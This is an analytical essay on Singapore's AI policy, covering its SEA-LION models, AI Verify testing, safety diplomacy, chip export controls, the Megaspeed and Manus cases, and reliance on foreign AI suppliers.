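AI Singapore has also released over a trillion tokens of text in 13 regional languages and dialects. It builds datasets with Google Research under Project SEALD and shares them through Aquarium, a platform developed with Google DeepMind. A new project, ATLAS, will extend this work to languages elsewhere in the Global South. If Google's next models handle Burmese better as a result, Singapore will have affected millions of people, most of whom will never hear of SEA-LION.

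Skills are the project's clearest product. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a minister, conceded that SEA-LION is not a frontier model and listed research capability and talent among the programme's aims. The documentation for version 4.5 credits 41 people, up from 25 in 2024, and engineers from industry now join the team to learn how to build and adapt models. These skills seem reasonable value for S$70 million across two model families, even if nobody abroad used the models.

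### Testing as an export

AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework, began with older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applications. A company uses software to test whether its own system treats groups fairly, whether the system's decisions can be explained, and whether it still works properly when the input changes slightly. The company also fills in a checklist about its procedures, such as who is responsible for the system and when a human can step in. There is no pass mark, but the company gets a report it can show to customers.

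Such tests work well when a system has only a few possible outputs. A chatbot can write anything, so the government extended the framework to generative AI and added Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Agents raise a further problem because they also take actions. Singapore published a governance framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for agentic AI in 2026, which it describes as the first from any government.

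The AI Verify Foundation, which develops the tools, had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026. Membership shows interest, but the Foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox gives a better idea of actual testing. In the Sandbox, independent firms test companies' finished AI applications rather than the underlying models, which is sensible because a hospital chatbot can give dangerous advice even if its model did well in the laboratory. The Sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. Officials turned the lessons into a starter kit for other testers, but 30 applications are far too few to make Singapore's tests a norm.

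Singapore's influence on other countries' AI rules depends on their governments finding its work convenient to copy. The European Union can make foreign companies follow its AI law because they want to sell to its 450 million people, but AI Verify is voluntary, and a company that ignores it might lose a cautious customer at most. The guide to AI governance that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, issued in 2024 closely follows Singapore's own earlier framework, though it is also voluntary. In 2023 Singapore and the American standards agency NIST published a table matching AI Verify to NIST's risk framework, which changed no American rule but was meant to save companies from doing the same work twice.

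Better proof of influence would be a foreign regulator accepting an AI Verify report as evidence of compliance, or a foreign ministry requiring one before it buys software. The most likely route is an international standard. Singapore is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. According to the Government of Singapore, no worldwide standard for this existed before. Companies follow a standard once a regulator or a large buyer refers to it, regardless of who wrote it. But Singapore would have to share the drafting with other countries, and few people would know which parts were its own.

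The government is also considering whether Singapore needs a general AI law. If it decides that voluntary frameworks are no longer enough at home, other countries may take them less seriously as a model.

### A place to meet

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities under three headings: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Two months earlier, the United States and Britain had declined to sign a much vaguer declaration at a summit in Paris.

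The Consensus binds nobody, which partly explains why scientists could agree where governments had not. It sets out research priorities, so a Chinese and an American laboratory can both support work on detecting deceptive models without accepting limits on what they build. Singapore's government says the document has since been cited internationally. It would be stronger evidence of influence if funders or AI companies had moved money towards its priorities.

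The second exchange, in May 2026, drew a similar number of people from 12 countries and covered newer problems such as agents. Its supporters included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American AI companies, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. Few places could get both to support the same meeting, which is probably the most distinctive thing Singapore offers in AI diplomacy. But Singapore can't make the participants agree. The government's strategy update describes an American turn towards deregulation, binding law in Europe and sharper rivalry over technology. It presents this fragmentation as a reason trusted hosts matter more, which is plausible for scientific talks but less so for common rules.

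Small states are easier for Singapore to influence. In 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook at the United Nations for the Forum of Small States, a group of more than 100 countries that Singapore founded in 1992. The playbook collects members' experience of making AI policy. A government with only a few officials working on AI may well borrow heavily from it, but small states have little influence over how the most powerful AI systems develop.

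Singapore's next opportunity is in its own region, as chair of ASEAN in 2027. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that it wants to align members' approaches to AI governance, ease the flow of data across borders and help smaller firms. ASEAN works by consensus, so a chair can set the agenda but can't impose rules. The government also promises to go beyond frameworks and playbooks and help its neighbours use AI. That takes longer and costs more than publishing a guide, and Singapore will hold the chair for only a year.

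## Does AI make Singapore less dependent on larger powers, or more?

Ministers say that being useful protects Singapore's freedom of action, but they seldom explain how. Pong Soon Wu, a doctoral student at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, spells out the reasoning in RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025). Small states rely on larger ones for security, markets and technology, which leaves them open to coercion. His examples include the blockade of Qatar in 2017 and China's dispute with Lithuania in 2022. He thinks AI gives small states four ways to respond:

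- **Become hard to do without.** A small state can host the data centres, cables, laboratories and skilled people that the AI industry needs. The more foreign companies depend on a place, the more it costs a larger power to harm it.
- **Build some capability at home.** The aim is to depend less on outsiders who could cut off supply, and nobody expects a small state to become an AI superpower.
- **Help write the rules.** Larger countries may accept a small one as an honest broker.
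- **Avoid choosing sides.** Singapore hosts Google, Amazon and Nvidia but also Alibaba and Huawei, so it keeps partners in both camps.

Pong concedes that AI "does not level the playing field", because the major powers hold most of the chips, computing power, energy, data and talent, and may use them as weapons. He claims only that AI gives small states more room to act.

The commentary's example of Ireland raises a doubt about whether hosting large technology companies protects a small state. It describes Ireland as a success because Google, Meta and Microsoft do AI research in Dublin, but also as a victim because it could not block European Union rulings on its tax arrangements with Apple, despite hosting the company.

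### What Singapore owns and what it hosts

The government has committed over S$1 billion (about US$785 million at the exchange rate Pong uses) to public AI research and talent between 2025 and 2030. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, puts the American data-centre project Stargate at US$500 billion in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), roughly 600 times as much. However, Stargate pays for buildings and chips, while Singapore's money pays mostly for researchers.

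Singapore's national research supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A+, has 320 Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than half the computing power that an American export rule of November 2026 treats as "significant" when rented to Chinese companies. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. By Nvidia's published speeds, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the whole machine comes to about 5 million. A new supercomputer, ASPIRE 2B, will add to this capacity.

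Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations by 2028, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7 billion by 2029, according to the Government of Singapore. Together that is about 30 times the public research budget. The government also steers local firms towards the big cloud providers. Its S$150 million Enterprise Compute Initiative gives firms cloud credits, AI tools and advice from the American companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and more than 350 firms have joined. State agencies worked with OpenAI to build the chatbot that helps citizens find government services.

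Chatham House argues that data centres at home give a country some added sovereignty, even if foreign firms build them. Singapore's courts and regulators have jurisdiction over a data centre on the island, which they wouldn't have over one in Virginia. But they can't make an American company keep supplying a model, or make Nvidia ship the next batch of chips.

Singapore rations new data centre capacity because it is short of land and power and has made climate commitments. Companies apply in rounds, and officials compare the applications on their strategic, economic, technical and environmental merits. A second round was under way in May 2026, and a separate scheme is open to companies that offer something unusual. The government also plans a Digital Infrastructure Act to raise environmental standards.

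Rationing data-centre space gives officials some bargaining power, since they can ask what an applicant will do for Singapore in return. It also limits how much any company can invest in the island, and so how much it would lose if Singapore got into trouble. Chatham House thinks energy may be where middle powers have the most leverage over AI, but Singapore lacks both the cheap fuel of the Gulf states and the cold air that cuts cooling bills in Canada and Finland.

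The government's approach is to fund research into AI that needs fewer resources, and to build a national computing platform that also draws on cloud services and partner centres abroad. Using centres abroad saves land and electricity at home, but it means Singapore needs the consent of more foreign governments.

### The November rule

If hosting American companies deterred American pressure, it should have helped Singapore in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The United States had been tightening controls on advanced chips for China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was released on 16 November and took effect three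 days later.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media are exempt.

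The rule also singles out Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States.

That exemption undermines the argument that American companies' billions in data centre investment would make it expensive for Washington to restrict Singapore. Amazon and Microsoft can keep filling their Singapore data centres, while a Singaporean university or telecoms company needs US government permission to buy the same chips. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls this a two-tier operating environment. It gives local firms another reason to rent from American cloud providers, which would make Singapore more dependent on them.

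Singapore will also find it harder to avoid taking sides. Its data centres will have to check whether a Chinese parent company directly or indirectly owns a client. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the American export system. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It can maintain that position in law, but companies there will still sort customers by American criteria.

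Singapore had already moved closer to the United States on chips. It is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. Seasia's *Singapore’s Silicon Shield and the New Geopolitics of AI in Southeast Asia*, an enthusiastic opinion piece from late 2025, described alignment with Western technology frameworks as "strategic insurance" that would help Singapore keep getting advanced chips. It said no other Southeast Asian country had won a place in such partnerships. By November 2026, Singapore was on the same list as Indonesia and Brazil.

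The trust Singapore has built over years may still limit the harm from the licensing rule. Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" for the country's companies with American officials. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also covers their statement, in which they stressed the rule of law and said they did not condone using Singapore to get around other countries' laws. If Singaporean firms get their licences within weeks, the rule will do little harm, but if licences take many months, American cloud providers will gain a lasting advantage.

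### Servers passing through

Singapore's role as a trading hub helps explain why it is on the list. Its police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere the companies had not declared.

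The servers came from the American firms Dell and Super Micro and may have contained Nvidia chips, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). By July 2026 the authorities had seized S$56 million in assets. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged five people and six companies by 13 November, and that the latest charges alone concerned 917 servers. The alleged offences, such as fraud and money laundering, are crimes under Singapore's own law.

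Nvidia's billing adds to the suspicion, because the company bills businesses in Singapore for products that it ships elsewhere. A minister told Parliament in 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. This arrangement is normal where multinationals handle their regional purchasing, but it makes it hard for outsiders to see where the chips go.

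The most prominent company in the inquiry is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud business that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials have been investigating whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. The investigation began in 2024, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Singapore's home ministry says it first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025, when officers from both countries visited Megaspeed together. The delay is only weak evidence of American distrust, because investigators often keep such cases quiet.

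The ministry's more telling complaint is that Singapore has repeatedly asked the United States since July 2025 to help it get information from Super Micro, and has received little. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. When asked the next day whether Washington had helped enough, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said of the information Singapore had requested, "Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

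The prime minister said Singapore and the United States were working on a mechanism to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement". Singapore would avoid enforcing American law itself by making it easier for Americans to do so. This is a reasonable trade for a country that needs the chips, but being useful to larger powers was supposed to protect Singapore from having to make such concessions.

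### Manus and the view from Beijing

China has also limited Singapore's usefulness. In *The Chinese threat to Singapore*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Alexander Still, a researcher at the National Strategy Project, describes the case of Manus, an AI agent. Its maker, the Beijing start-up Butterfly Effect, raised $75 million in April 2025 in a round led by an American venture capital firm. The US Treasury began investigating the deal under rules that limit American investment in Chinese AI. In July the company moved its headquarters and 40 core staff to Singapore and dropped plans for a Chinese version of Manus.

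The move worked at first. The company reached a valuation of $2 billion and announced in December that it was selling Manus to Meta. China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and on 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the sale and told the parties to withdraw it. The authorities also barred the founders from leaving China.

According to Still, Beijing has extended its authority into Singapore and weakened the promise that incorporating there puts a company beyond its reach. That is probably right for companies with Chinese roots, but Beijing had leverage over the company in this case because its founders were in China. Beijing would find it much harder to stop a start-up from Singapore or India with nobody in China.

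Still, the Manus case and the November rule both damage Singapore's business of connecting China and the United States. Chinese companies came to Singapore partly for American capital and chips. China now blocks some of the sales to American buyers, and the United States blocks access to some of the computing power.

In a commentary summarised by Singapore Management University, the Singaporean commentators Annie Koh and Khoo Guan Seng argue that neutrality may stop protecting Singapore once other countries expect it to pick a technological side. They want Singapore to keep making itself indispensable instead.

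But it is hard to name anything in AI that only Singapore can provide. Data centres can go to Malaysia, and companies can test software elsewhere. Singapore may have a stronger position in undersea cables and chipmaking, older businesses that don't depend on how widely Singaporeans use AI. It has more than 25 undersea cables, according to Pong, and makes roughly a tenth of the world's chips, according to Seasia. Moving a chip plant takes years, so a country that wanted to punish Singapore would have to consider its own chip supply.

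### What happens if a model disappears?

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US government directive. The directive cited national security and applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to comply. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Roy Ka-Wei Lee (2026), a computer scientist at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, treats the suspension as a warning. Lee writes that "access is not the same as control", and that a country can use AI widely and still be vulnerable.

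Losing access to an AI model does damage faster than losing access to new chips. A country cut off from new chips can keep running its old ones and has a few years to adjust, but a bank that uses a model to check customers' identities has a problem the same day if the supplier withdraws it. Wider use of AI therefore makes Singapore more exposed to such withdrawals, unless the people who install AI also plan for losing it.

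Lee wants Singapore to keep using foreign AI, but with important services able to work with more than one model. He does not want the country to build its own frontier models. A public service assistant, for instance, could use a small local model for routine questions and a frontier model for hard ones, and leave sensitive decisions to officials. If the frontier model became unavailable, the service would get slower or lose some features but keep running. He also wants Singapore to map which critical services depend on which suppliers, and to judge each partnership with a foreign company by the skills Singapore gains from it.

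Having several AI suppliers protects a hospital if one company goes bankrupt or changes its terms. It gives much less protection against the US government if all the suppliers are American, since one directive could cover them all. Adding Chinese models helps, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut Singapore off at the same time. But a Chinese model may be unacceptable for some of the uses where a backup matters most, such as defence or work shared with American partners.

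Open-weight models are the better safeguard because downloaded copies keep working. Chatham House calls reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on proprietary ones, though it still counts as dependence. The copies become outdated, but that may not matter much for a backup. Lee points out that many practical tasks don't need the most powerful model, and that regional models such as SEA-LION could keep routine services running.

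The models would need chips to run on, and Singapore's small computing capacity seems more useful for this than the comparison with Stargate suggested. The 320 chips in ASPIRE 2A+ could not train a frontier model, but the 27-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION fits on one of them. A few hundred chips could therefore keep many essential services going at a lower standard. However, ASPIRE was built for research, and somebody would have to decide in advance which services get priority in an emergency. In its May update, the government said only that it would "intervene where appropriate" to help companies get computing power.

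### Is this a small country's problem?

Asilah Azil and Timothy Yap (2026) are more optimistic. In *How Singapore can run the global AI race on its own terms*, they argue that size doesn't determine success in technology, citing China's Kimi and Japan's Sakana, which challenge far better-funded laboratories. These examples show that a clever team can compete with less money, which is good news for a Singaporean start-up. But both are small companies in large countries, so they don't show that a small state can resist a large one.

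Chatham House's figures suggest that much larger economies also depend on American technology companies. The European Union plans to spend €20 billion on a network of "AI factories", about 5% of Stargate's budget, and will still depend on American cloud companies. The United Arab Emirates has energy and money but needs Nvidia and OpenAI for its giant data centre. Even with ten times as many people, Singapore would still import its chips and most of its models.

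The institute therefore treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and recommends four ways to increase it. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI powers, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using technology from several countries. Singapore mostly specialises and hedges. It concentrates on talent and on applications in fields such as finance and urban planning, and it buys technology from both AI powers. The events of November 2026 made hedging riskier, because a data centre with large Chinese customers may now lose its supply of American chips.

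Singapore has developed sharing with other countries less than its other options. If a group of countries pooled computing power and agreed to keep one another's essential services running, each member would have a backup outside the United States and China. Singapore's planned links to partner centres abroad could be a start, if it chose the partners for their reliability in a crisis as well as their spare capacity.

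### Fewer conscripts

Singapore conscripts its young men, so its low birth rate is also a military problem. Babies born now will reach conscription age in the mid-2040s, when there will be far fewer conscripts than today. The newest arm of the armed forces, the Digital and Intelligence Service, uses AI for surveillance, simulated operations and cyber defence, according to RSIS. Software that sifts camera and sensor data can save analysts' time, and unmanned boats and aircraft can patrol, although people still have to operate and repair them.

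Military AI tools can make up for a shortage of soldiers, but larger forces can buy them too, and if both sides gain equally, the smaller one remains just as outmatched. Singapore could still deter a larger force without matching it if the attacker's likely losses outweighed the gains, and cheap unmanned systems may help with that. But an attacker can also use cheap drones, and Singapore is a city with one main island and nowhere to fall back to.
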